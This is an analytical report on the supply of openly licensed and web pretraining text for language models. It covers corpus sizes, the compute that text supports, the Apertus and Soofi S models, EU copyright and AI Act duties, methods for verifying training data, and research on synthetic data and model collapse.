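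The Open License Corpus, one of the first open corpora built for training language models, appeared in 2023 with 228 billion tokens. In spring 2024, Pleias released Common Corpus with 500 billion words of library texts (*Releasing Common Corpus*), which would be around 800 billion tokens at the ratio in its later paper. By November, Common Corpus had passed two trillion tokens, according to *Releasing the largest multilingual open pretraining dataset* (2024). The open supply had grown roughly ninefold in little more than a year. Common Corpus has grown by only about 13% since then.

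| Collection | Year | Tokens (billions) | Mostly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open License Corpus | 2023 | 228 | English law, science, code and books |
| Common Corpus | 2024 on | 2,270 (version 2.5) | Library scans, government documents, code |
| KL3M | 2025 | 1,200 to 1,350 | US government documents |
| Common Pile (filtered) | 2025 | 460 | English papers, code and forums |
| Institutional Books | 2025 | 242 | Old books from Harvard's library |
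| German Commons | 2025 | 155 | German newspapers and books |
| GPT-NL Public Corpus | 2026 | 36 (new Dutch text) | Dutch government documents and archives |

These sizes are only roughly comparable because each project counts with its own tokenizer. Outside estimates of the Common Pile differ even more. Langlais and colleagues put it at one trillion tokens and Gienapp and colleagues at two trillion or more, while its makers kept 460 billion for training. The collections also overlap, since several include the same patents, court opinions, Wikipedia articles and code.

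The easy gains probably came from combining already digitised archives, and later projects took more work to add much less text. German Commons combines 41 sources, but nearly half of its 155 billion tokens came from Common Corpus. Historical newspapers and cultural texts, mainly old books, make up 82% of German Commons. Science makes up half a percent and economics even less.

The Dutch project is the most instructive because its makers needed a working national model, not just a corpus. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs funds the model, GPT-NL, and the team asked ministries, courts and archives directly for their documents. Municipal council papers supplied 14 billion of the 36 billion Dutch tokens. Another 7.5 billion came from English and Spanish video transcripts that the team translated by machine and Wikidata entries that a language model rewrote as Dutch sentences. The team left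 out Wikipedia because of its share-alike licence.

Van Oort and colleagues say their corpus still contains little recent information about the world. To fill the gap, the project signed agreements with Dutch news publishers and other partners for about 25 billion more Dutch tokens, which it will not release. For a language the size of Dutch, then, publishers still hold text that developers want and can't get elsewhere under an open licence.

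### How much compute the text would support

How much these totals matter for governance depends on how much text a large training run needs. The usual starting point is a 2022 study in which DeepMind researchers trained more than 400 models to find the best way to split a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. They found that the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, now known as the Chinchilla ratio after the model they built with it.

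The arithmetic takes two steps. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute = 6 × parameters × tokens. The Chinchilla rule sets tokens = 20 × parameters, which means parameters = tokens ÷ 20. Putting the second formula into the first gives

compute = 6 × tokens² ÷ 20 = 0.3 × tokens².

Dividing a run's compute by 0.3 and taking the square root gives the amount of text it needs. The table shows the results for four sizes of run. Lawmakers have used the middle two, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, as thresholds for regulation.

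| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens needed | Passes over 2.27 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.8 |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 2.5 |
| 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 18 trillion | 8 |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 25 |

The need for text grows much more slowly than compute, contrary to what Hausenloy and colleagues wrote. Each tenfold increase in compute in the table requires only about 3.2 times more text. This helps anyone who relies on open text, because doubling the supply quadruples the compute it can support.

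One pass over Common Corpus would support a training run of about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than Google's PaLM used in 2022. Four passes would support about 2.5 × 10²⁵ if repeated text were as useful as new text. That is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. By this measure, there is enough open text to train a model that was at the frontier three or four years ago.

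Uncertainty about how much of the text is usable has a large effect on the estimate, because the formula squares the number of tokens. Nobody has tested how much the whole of Common Corpus would shrink under stricter rules. If it shrank as much as its German part did, about 1.4 trillion tokens would remain, enough for 6 × 10²³ operations in one pass. Adding up every collection in the list above as if none overlapped gives about 4.7 trillion tokens and nearly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, so even the most generous count of existing open corpora falls short of 10²⁵ operations in a single pass.

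### What repetition costs

A developer with too little text can train on it more than once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this in 2023, using models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. Up to about four passes, repeated text was almost as good as fresh text. After that each pass helped less, and beyond about 40, further passes did not help. By then the model has learned most of the general patterns in the text, and more passes mainly teach it to memorise the wording.

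On those results, a 10²⁵ run on Common Corpus looks feasible, since it needs only two or three passes. A 10²⁶ run needs eight, by which point losses have begun. The Comma team suspected that repeating its small sources up to 16 times had somewhat reduced performance. A 10²⁷ run would need 25 passes and waste much of the compute.

The four-pass limit may be too high for models this large. A 10²⁵ FLOP run under the Chinchilla rule trains a model with about 290 billion parameters, more than thirty times the largest that Muennighoff and colleagues tested, and larger models memorise text more readily. Repeating a corpus also repeats its errors, such as those in bad scans of 1880s newspapers, and doesn't supply the kinds of text it lacks, such as blogs and recipes.

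### Why the rule is only a yardstick

Under the rule, the 2.27 trillion tokens in Pleias's corpus could support a model with about 114 billion parameters. But Pleias wrote in its November 2024 announcement that all the open datasets together were too small for models much larger than a few billion parameters.

Pleias is describing what developers now do. The Chinchilla rule minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given quality and ignores the cost of running it afterwards. A company that answers billions of requests would rather train a smaller model on far more text, because each request then costs less. The smallest Qwen3 model has 600 million parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which Langlais and colleagues calculate as 3,000 times the amount the rule recommends. The Comma model trained on 2 trillion tokens used about 290 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio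 Common Corpus would support a model of about 8 billion parameters.

The biggest models stay closer to the rule. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 37 per parameter. But many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the parameters work on each token, so each token takes less compute to process. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens with roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For that much compute, the rule gives 3.3 trillion tokens.

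Other changes reduce the need for human text. Developers spend a growing share of their compute on post-training and train on model-generated text. Better filtering also makes each token more useful for training. Nobody outside the companies knows how these effects balance in the newest models.

The amount of text that developers report using is a more direct comparison. Langlais and colleagues list recent models, including DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen3, that were trained on between 14 and 36 trillion tokens. A developer would have to repeat Common Corpus 6 to 16 times to match that. So open text alone is probably enough to match the compute of a 2023 frontier model, but not the amount of text that developers now consider normal. The shortage would not hold back a frontier developer, though, while FineWeb and similar collections remain free to download.

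### When human text runs out

Developers who use copyrighted web text will eventually face a shortage too. In the best-known forecast, Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and some repeated use in training. They projected that if training sets kept growing at the same rate, developers would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

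A simple check gives a similar date. Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens in 2025, and if the largest training set doubled every year from there, it would pass 300 trillion in about 2028. In 2022, however, the same group expected good text to run out before 2026. It later revised that date because carefully filtered web pages worked as well as hand-picked sources, and because models could learn from the same text several times.

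The date could move again in either direction. Site owners who block crawlers reduce what law-abiding developers can collect, and a growing share of new web pages is machine-written. Developers may also stop enlarging their pretraining sets before the text runs out if they get better returns from post-training and generated text.

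## Apertus and the EU's rules on training data

Developers short of openly licensed text have mostly turned to web pages whose owners never agreed to their use in training. Apertus, a Swiss public language model, was also trained on ordinary web pages, most of them probably still under copyright, but its developers left out sites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling. They excluded these sites' pages even when Common Crawl had copied them years before the owner opted out.

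ETH Zurich and EPFL built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that they trained both on 15 trillion tokens, more than six times the size of Common Corpus. The text covers 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it is in languages other than English. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

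The team calls Apertus fully open because it published the weights, the code, the list of datasets and the scripts that rebuild the training text. The text itself is still not an open corpus. Hernández-Cano and colleagues describe their data as permissively licensed, but most of it comes from FineWeb and its multilingual successor FineWeb-2, whose permissive licence covers the collection and not the individual web pages.

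### Applying refusals to old crawls

Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt file at the time of each crawl. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles crawled in 2016 are still in the archive and can appear in any corpus that draws on it.

To remove such pages, the Swiss team ranked web domains by how much text they contribute to FineWeb and FineWeb-2, and took the top million English and the top million non-English domains. In January 2025 they fetched the current robots.txt file from every domain that still answered and checked whether it blocked any of a list of AI crawlers. They then went through all the crawls from 2013 to 2024 and deleted whatever those rules blocked. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

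The method treats the lack of a readable robots.txt file as consent, so the team kept pages from sites without one. The site's operator controls the file, so a freelance writer cannot use it to withdraw an article from a magazine's website. The file also has no effect on copies elsewhere.

Other filters replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders, and dropped the most toxic 5% of documents in nine languages. The toxicity classifiers were built to detect prejudice and violence, not dangerous scientific content.

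The team also changed the training to stop the model from memorising text. A method called Goldfish loss gives the model no feedback on about one in fifty of its token predictions, which makes longer passages hard to learn word for word. The team tested this by planting passages from old Project Gutenberg books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and the model still did not recite them. This should help in Europe, where the Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its model had memorised.

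### Results and the 2026 successor

The table gives percentage scores for the pretrained models and others of similar size. The first column averages six tests of general language understanding. The second shows results on MMLU, the exam questions used earlier. INCLUDE tests regional knowledge in 44 languages, and the last column averages seven tests of factual knowledge, including MMLU and INCLUDE.

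| Model | Language understanding | MMLU | INCLUDE | Factual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Apertus 8B** | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 60.5 | 33.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 63.4 | 48.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 71.9 | 53.9 | 58.6 |
| **Apertus 70B** | 67.5 | 65.2 | 57.0 | 58.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 71.9 | 50.6 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
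| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 | 69.7 | 72.5 |

Apertus 8B is about as good as Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on a similar number of tokens. It does slightly worse on English exam questions and better on regional knowledge, as one would expect from its mix of languages.

The 70B model is disappointing. It has almost nine times as many parameters as the small one but scores less than four points higher on MMLU, while Llama gains more than twelve points with size. OLMo 2 32B, another fully open model, beats it on MMLU with less than half the parameters. The opt-outs probably aren't the reason, because both Apertus models were trained on the same text and the small one performed about as well as its rivals. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, too low for the large model.

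The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that they continued training the original models, on about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B version and 2 trillion for the 70B. The new models accept images and audio, can reason before answering and beat their predecessors on nearly every test. Xu and colleagues say, however, that fully open models trail those whose developers release only the weights.

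Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in CSCS's announcement (2026) that Apertus does not aim to compete with private companies' frontier models. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive documents in-house. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that people downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but that weaknesses on key tasks limited its appeal. Public AI, which runs the model for international users, promises Apertus 2 in "months, not years" in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

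### What obeying opt-outs costs

Some of the same Swiss researchers had already measured how much performance a model loses when its developer obeys opt-outs. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) defines the data compliance gap as the difference in test scores between two models that differ only in whether their training data excludes sites that had opted out.

The researchers started from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational. Removing sites that had opted out by January 2025 cut the tokens by 8%. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 billion tokens of each version. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not those had opted out, which cut another 4% of the tokens.

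| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Winogrande | Average, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32.0 | 42.0 | 71.5 | 52.2 | 42.5 |
| Opt-outs removed | 32.0 | 42.0 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 42.8 |
| Opt-outs and all news removed | 31.8 | 42.0 | 70.6 | 55.2 | 42.6 |

The two models score almost the same on general knowledge. The compliant model averages slightly higher only because of Winogrande, where guessing would score 50. Without that test, the model trained on everything leads by a negligible 0.3 points. But models this small score only a few points above guessing on MMLU, so a modest difference might not show up there.

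The gap was clearer in specialised knowledge. The compliant model did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to fool language models. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the loss of scientific, medical and news sites.

To measure the effect by subject, Fan and colleagues took models trained on compliant text and finished the training with some of the excluded pages added back. Adding medical pages made no consistent difference in a run of 100 billion tokens. In a run of 1.7 trillion, it raised the score on PubMedQA, a test drawn from biomedical papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and the score on a set of public-health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding news pages or maths and science pages brought no clear gain. The medical gap appeared only in the longer run, which suggests that studies of small models may understate it. The researchers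 say they do not know how the gap changes with scale, or what will happen as more owners opt out.

The general gap is so small partly because text gets copied from site to site. Fan and colleagues searched both corpora for documents sharing a run of 50 tokens with pages from nytimes.com. These made up 0.354% of the full corpus and 0.267% of the compliant one, so about three quarters of the overlap remained despite the newspaper's refusal. Many of these documents were articles that other sites had republished. The compliant model showed slightly less knowledge of the newspaper's stories and reproduced slightly less of their wording.

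A website owner can thus keep some wording out of a model if its developer cooperates, but can do little to slow training. Even if text were a developer's only limit, the Chinchilla arithmetic implies that having 8% less of it would reduce the compute the developer could use by about 15%. Developers are not yet that short of text.

### What EU law requires

The opt-outs matter in Europe because of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. One lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot opt out. The other, which European judges apply to AI training, allows owners to opt out. For online material, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

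The directive is unclear about whether an opt-out applies to copies made lawfully beforehand, so Apertus's retroactive rule is probably stricter than the law requires. The Swiss universities might also have relied on the research exception, but that exception is poorly suited to a model that any company may use commercially.

The EU's AI Act adds two duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Providers must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including finding and obeying opt-outs. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using a template from the European Commission. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from these two duties. The Act's preamble applies the copyright duty wherever the training took place, so that developers gain no advantage in Europe by training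 in a country with looser rules. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission received in July 2025, explains how to meet the copyright duty, and its signatories promise to obey robots.txt.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027, so many well-known systems can go without a summary until that date. On the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

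Under the preamble, the Commission's AI Office should monitor whether providers have a policy and a summary, but should not assess the training data work by work. This makes it much easier to penalise a provider for a missing summary than for an inaccurate one.

### What a summary reveals

The eight-page *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which the Swiss National AI Institute filed for Apertus 1.5, gives a good idea of what the public can learn about a model's training data. The first part of the template covers the provider, the model's name and release date, and the data's types, approximate size, latest collection date and languages. The second covers each type of source: public datasets, data licensed from rights holders, other private datasets, crawled pages, users' conversations and synthetic data. The last covers the measures for obeying opt-outs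 and removing illegal content.

Developers report the size of their training text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle range spans a factor of ten thousand and would include both the Comma models' training text and all of Common Corpus. The Swiss team volunteered a figure of 17 trillion tokens.

The list of datasets shows that Apertus 1.5 added web text and code that the chip company Nvidia had collected and released for download. It also shows that the team reused its January 2025 list of opt-outs, although the newest data dates from April 2026. The new training text may therefore still include older pages from a site that first opted out in the summer of 2025. In the model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team promises only to respect opt-outs where possible.

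The summary also has minor gaps. The team says it excluded share-alike data, but it lists a speech collection under "CC-BY-SA / CC-BY" without saying which part it used. It answers yes to the question about crawlers but names no crawler or site. The public can raise these points only because the team disclosed so much.

The Commission cannot use the training-data summary to refuse a dataset, and the form has no questions about hazardous knowledge. The power to refuse stays with website owners, and Fan and colleagues measured how their opt-outs affect model performance. A publisher can use the summary to find out where to complain, which is easiest when the developer names a public corpus that the publisher can search for its own pages. The report that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed would hold more detail and would go to a government auditor instead of being published.

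### Checking a summary

The easiest way for a dishonest developer to misreport its training data is to leave out a source. Detecting this requires evidence about the training run itself, which researchers call proof-of-training-data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines it as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a model.

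Their starting point resembles the check that Chan and colleagues proposed for a public data trust, in which the verifier repeats parts of the training from saved copies of the model. Chan and colleagues noted that a developer could evade this check by first training a model on a secret dataset and then presenting it as untrained.

Choi and colleagues close this gap by having the developer commit in advance to a random seed, the number from which software generates a model's initial weights. The verifier can regenerate those weights and confirm that the model had learned nothing beforehand. Their other method relies on a model briefly predicting a document unusually well after training on it. By comparing saved copies of the model from before and after a stretch of training, the verifier can test whether a listed document was used. In their experiments, these checks caught every attack known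 from earlier work.

Repeating every stretch of training would take as much compute as the original run, so a verifier has to sample. Companies may also not want to hand over their weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the procedure does not work when the developer cannot know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training material. It also lists as unsolved the problem of proving that a dataset was *not* used, which is the proof a regulator would need to catch an omission.

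Statistical tests on the finished model are easier to run but give weaker evidence. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites results showing that such tests cannot reliably show whether a large model was trained on a particular record. It concludes that developers should commit to their data before training.

Cryptography may eventually offer a better option in zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. An auditor can then ask questions about the hidden dataset, such as how many documents came from a certain newspaper, and receive an answer with a proof. The survey treats such systems as early prototypes. *Training Witnesses* (2026) adds that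 some of them handle only tiny models and that formal proofs of training require a lot of computation.

*Training Witnesses* proposes a method that needs less computation and records a quick fingerprint of the model at each training step. It is meant to prove either that a dataset was used or that it was not. If the method holds up on large models, it would fill the gap that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* identified, but the developer would have to keep the fingerprints from the first step onward, which the Commission's template does not require.

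Apertus is unusually easy to check because its team published intermediate copies of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. Anyone with enough chips could repeat part of the training run. The Commission has far less to examine when a company keeps these materials private.

### Soofi S and the downloadable web

Soofi S, a model for German and English released in July 2026 and funded by the German economy ministry, shows how much a public developer can do with web text that others have already collected. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on 26.7 trillion tokens, nearly twice as many as were used for Apertus 1.0. The model has 31.6 billion parameters but uses only about 3.2 billion for each token, so the run took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, a twelfth of what Apertus 70B needed.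 The team trained it in Munich in about seven weeks, using at most 512 Nvidia chips.

Most of the text came from Nvidia. Three releases of its filtered Common Crawl text supplied about half of the 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats, in the first phase. Nvidia had added rewritten versions of the pages and question-and-answer pairs. It had also sorted the pages into quality tiers, so the German team could repeat the best and skip the worst. German Commons, the openly licensed collection, was one of many smaller sources.

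The only source that needed a commercial licence was Genios, a German press database, which provided 193 million articles from 916 newspaper and trade-press archives, or 1.3% of the first phase. Droste and colleagues cannot republish those articles, but they say anyone could rebuild about 99% of the mixture from public sources. They made up for the shortage of good German text partly by machine-translating English web pages, which leaves German publishers with less bargaining power than the Dutch publishers who supplied GPT-NL.

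In Droste and colleagues' tests, Soofi S had the highest average score of the fully open models compared. It led OLMo 3 32B by 1.5 points in English and Apertus 70B by 5.9 points in German. Soofi S's training data included paraphrased practice questions from 25 standard tests, and the team disclosed contamination in four of these sets and withdrew a group of results. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much opt-outs reduce performance, because Soofi S had more text, a newer design and far more practice material than Apertus.

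Apertus is more informative about access to training data. Strictly open corpora are too small for a training run of this size, but downloadable web corpora are large enough, and developers who use them don't have to crawl the web themselves. Websites' blocks on crawlers therefore don't affect these developers, who also benefit from Nvidia's or Hugging Face's filtering. The Swiss team's retroactive deletions apply only to its own copy, so anyone can still download the original corpora with the deleted material included.

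Governments that want to limit who can obtain good pretraining text should therefore worry more about FineWeb and Nvidia's collections than about the Common Pile. Developers can rely on these collections less than on open corpora, though. Hosts could withdraw them, as happened to Books3, Nvidia could stop publishing new ones, or a court could rule that training on them is unlawful. Public projects such as Apertus and Soofi S would probably have to comply with such a ruling, and they would then need open corpora much more than they do now.

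## SYNTH, FinePhrase and generated text

Open corpora are small, so a developer who had to rely on them would look for ways to stretch them, such as having a language model write more text. This synthetic data is already common. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia has rephrased about two trillion tokens of web text this way. The German team behind Soofi S trained on rewritten pages from Nvidia. If generated text can replace human text, withholding human text can't slow developers down for long.

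### How a model writes training text

Developers usually start with a human-written seed document, such as a web page, and have a generator model rewrite it or write something new based on it. They then check the output, discard the bad samples, and mix the rest with ordinary human text to train a new model.

The second step can be as simple as a prompt. Niklaus and colleagues asked a generator to turn each document into a maths word problem and solve it step by step, so a page about a bakery might become a question about how much flour it uses in a week. In other prompts, they asked for a table, a tutorial or a list of frequently asked questions. Some developers instead fine-tune the generator on examples of the output they want, which takes more work at the start but gives them more control over variety.

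Software can check a generated maths answer by recomputing it, but a second model usually has to grade generated prose. Pleias, the maker of Common Corpus, generally got better models when it dropped badly reasoned samples, even though this left it with less text.

Early projects relied heavily on textbooks that models wrote from scratch. Microsoft's Phi-1, a small model from 2023, learned from about 7 billion tokens of textbook-style material and rivalled models ten times its size at programming. By 2024, Phi-4's training text included about 400 billion generated tokens, some 40% of the total. Tramel (2026) notes in lecture slides that this is far below the roughly 10 trillion tokens that frontier models need. He doubts that the approach can scale, because nobody can list everything a model ought to know. Rewriting existing documents avoids that problem because the documents already determine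 which topics the new text covers.

### SYNTH

Pleias took the idea unusually far by training models only on generated text. Pleias' *SYNTH* (2025) announced the corpus, which starts from the 50,000 "vital articles" that Wikipedia's editors have picked as covering the most important topics. Pleias added 8,698 more on subjects such as law, medicine and chemistry, and about 3,700 pages from Wikibooks, mostly about cooking. From about 80 million tokens of this seed text, it generated 79.6 million samples containing about 75 billion tokens, according to Pleias' dataset card. That is more than 900 generated tokens for every human-written one.

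According to *It's All Training* (2026), the full paper on the project, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about 130 million tokens of examples, which Pleias used to fine-tune two smaller generators. Those generators then wrote most of the text.

One of these generators reads a passage and writes a question about it. Software first randomly picks the question's type, difficulty, language and style, and the kind of person asking. Pleias found that when it prompted a single large model with rotating instructions, the questions were all very similar. For one question in five, the right response is to hedge, correct a false premise or refuse.

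The other generator receives the question, the passage and a closely related passage. It then writes out reasoning and an answer as if it were working the answer out without the source. Because the samples already look like conversations with an assistant, a model trained on them needs no separate post-training.

In its announcement, Pleias said the final training runs took under 1,000 H100-hours (one H100-hour is one Nvidia H100 chip running for an hour) and the whole project took 20,000. A later job-by-job count came to 16,044 hours, two thirds of them for generating text. These amounts are very small by industry standards. But Pleias wrote that fully synthetic training will not realistically build a "gpt-5 at home", at least for now and perhaps ever.

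The most useful experiment for judging open corpora compares SYNTH with ordinary Wikipedia text. Pleias trained three models of 600 million parameters that differed only in their training data: SYNTH, the whole English Wikipedia, and educational PDFs collected from the web. The SYNTH model averaged 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests, against 26.1% for the Wikipedia model and 25.1% for the PDF model. On eight tests with open-ended questions, the three models averaged 24.3%, 10.2% and 13.5%, respectively.

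In this case, generated text added a lot to an openly licensed source, Wikipedia. SYNTH also started from less than 1% as much text as the Wikipedia model had.

The comparison favors SYNTH in two ways, however. First, the Wikipedia model was trained on about 17 passes over its 9 billion tokens, far past the point where repetition starts to lose value, and the Common Pile mixture would have been a much stronger baseline. Second, the format of the tests helped SYNTH. Neither of the other models could produce valid multiple-choice answers until Pleias briefly post-trained it, and both still scored at chance on MMLU afterwards. Some of the gap therefore reflects how well training on SYNTH prepares a model to take tests.

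Pleias also says that SYNTH beats web data at equal compute, but this is true only if you count the training run alone. The SYNTH model took 843 GPU-hours to train, and generating the corpus took another 6,145. Even if the generation hours are split evenly among the four models in the paper, the SYNTH model used about two and a half times as much compute as the model trained on Wikipedia.

SYNTH expands its seed encyclopedia articles a thousandfold, which gives a model many ways to learn what is in them but teaches it little else. Pleias asked its largest SYNTH model about 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the seed articles, and it declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 20% for seed subjects. When it did answer, it got 62% of checkable facts right, down from 82% for seed subjects. OLMoE, a model of similar active size trained on web text, declined 7% of the time and got 81% of the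 facts right.

### The FinePhrase study

The best independent test of SYNTH comes from the study by Niklaus and colleagues, most of whom work at Hugging Face. They generated more than a trillion tokens to compare ways of writing training text, and used the results to build a 486-billion-token dataset called FinePhrase. For each comparison they trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens and averaged its scores on 12 tests. Half of the training data was their own rewritten text, and the rest was original web pages.

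| Training text | How it was made | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems + web pages | Rephrased web text | **15.31** |
| Tables + web pages | Rephrased web text | 14.83 |
| FAQs + web pages | Rephrased web text | 14.45 |
| Tutorials + web pages | Rephrased web text | 14.30 |
| DCLM | Filtered web text | 13.77 |
| Nemotron-HQ-Synth (Nvidia) | Rephrased web text | 13.54 |
| FineWeb, best-rated pages | Filtered web text | 11.82 |
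| Cosmopedia | Textbooks written from scratch | 10.33 |
| SYNTH | Generated from Wikipedia | 10.03 |
| FineWeb, worst-rated pages | Web text | 8.83 |

Models trained on SYNTH did much worse than models trained on DCLM, a good web corpus, which seems to contradict Pleias' own results. This is most likely because the two groups tested their models differently. Niklaus and colleagues showed each model three solved examples and had it fill in the next answer. Pleias asks its questions in a chat format and lets the model reason first, as SYNTH trains it to do. The 21-billion-token runs also covered at most a quarter of SYNTH, while Pleias' 600-million-parameter model went through it twice. Each test suits the approach of the group that ran it, so I would not treat either as conclusive.

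SYNTH's model scored about half as high as DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, the tests of everyday situations on which the Common Pile also does badly. All four of the new rephrasing formats beat DCLM on average, mostly through large gains in reading comprehension and school science, but they also scored below it on HellaSwag and PIQA. Generators seem to be worst at supplying the informal writing that open corpora lack.

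Niklaus and colleagues also caution that some of the gains may come from the question-and-answer format. Most tests use the same format, so a model trained on millions of such examples has an advantage that may not carry over to other uses.

Bigger generators added little. When Google's Gemma 3 wrote the maths problems, the version with 270 million parameters was too weak. The score peaked at 15.31 with the 1-billion-parameter version and was 14.76 with the 27-billion-parameter version. The pattern roughly held for trained models of up to 6.2 billion parameters, although a more complicated prompt benefited from a 4-billion-parameter generator.

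Variety in the generated text mattered more than how closely it followed the prompt. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, Alibaba's Qwen 3 followed the maths prompt perfectly, while only 68% of those from SmolLM2, a small Hugging Face model, contained a complete solution. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text were better. Qwen 3's outputs followed a template, and in a larger sample more than three quarters of them opened with the same word. This supports Pleias' decision to randomise its questions.

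Rewriting also made poor pages useful for training. Models trained on half good web pages and half rewritten bad ones scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for models trained on good pages alone. If the same holds for badly scanned newspapers and patents, which make up much of the open supply, rewriting could make them far more useful. But the study used only web text as seeds, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test on the Common Pile or Common Corpus.

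The data company DatologyAI has tested rephrasing at a larger scale, on models of up to 8 billion parameters and datasets of up to a trillion tokens. Its paper *BeyondWeb* reports that its text beat the strongest public synthetic datasets. The company sells this kind of work and did not release the data. When Niklaus and colleagues tried two of its prompts, neither beat DCLM.

### Training on generated text alone

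Niklaus and colleagues trained further models on their rewritten text with no web pages mixed in.

| Format | Generated text only | Half web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| FAQs | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

The researchers conclude that a developer should always mix in human text. The results clearly support this for three of the four formats, but not for maths problems, whose scores with and without human text differ by less than the normal variation between runs. Maths problems alone still beat DCLM's 13.77. In another experiment, the researchers varied the generated share from 10% to 90%. Every mixture beat DCLM, and the best results came at 60% to 80%.

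A developer with limited open text could therefore probably use it for less than half of the training mixture. On these figures, a trillion good human tokens might support a run of three or four trillion tokens, though the experiments were hundreds of times smaller.

### Model collapse

Generated text becomes risky when developers train on it repeatedly. Suppose each new model learns only from text the previous model wrote. If one document in a million mentions a rare fact, a sample of a million documents has about a 37% chance of leaving it out, and then no later model can learn it. Errors also build up because each model copies the previous one's mistakes. Researchers call this degradation model collapse.

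Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) summarises their finding as two stages: the model first drifts away from real text, then permanently loses rare events. A 2023 study of image generators found that repeatedly training on synthetic data alone steadily reduces variety. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved that under some conditions even 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, which *Context Collapse* (2026) describes as "strong" model collapse.

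Most later work suggests that model collapse is avoidable, though much depends on whether developers add generated text to human text or replace human text with it. *Position* (2025) argues that people misunderstand model collapse. It reviews proofs that a model's error grows without limit if each round of training data replaces the last, but stays bounded if the data accumulates, even as the human share shrinks towards zero. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a similar result under standard statistical assumptions. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

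Theorists still disagree about how much human text is needed to prevent model collapse. A proof cited in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* shows that keeping any fixed share of real data in each round of training limits how far the model can drift. But that limit can still allow large errors, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) finds that developers need more human data than earlier work implied. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when there is no real data.

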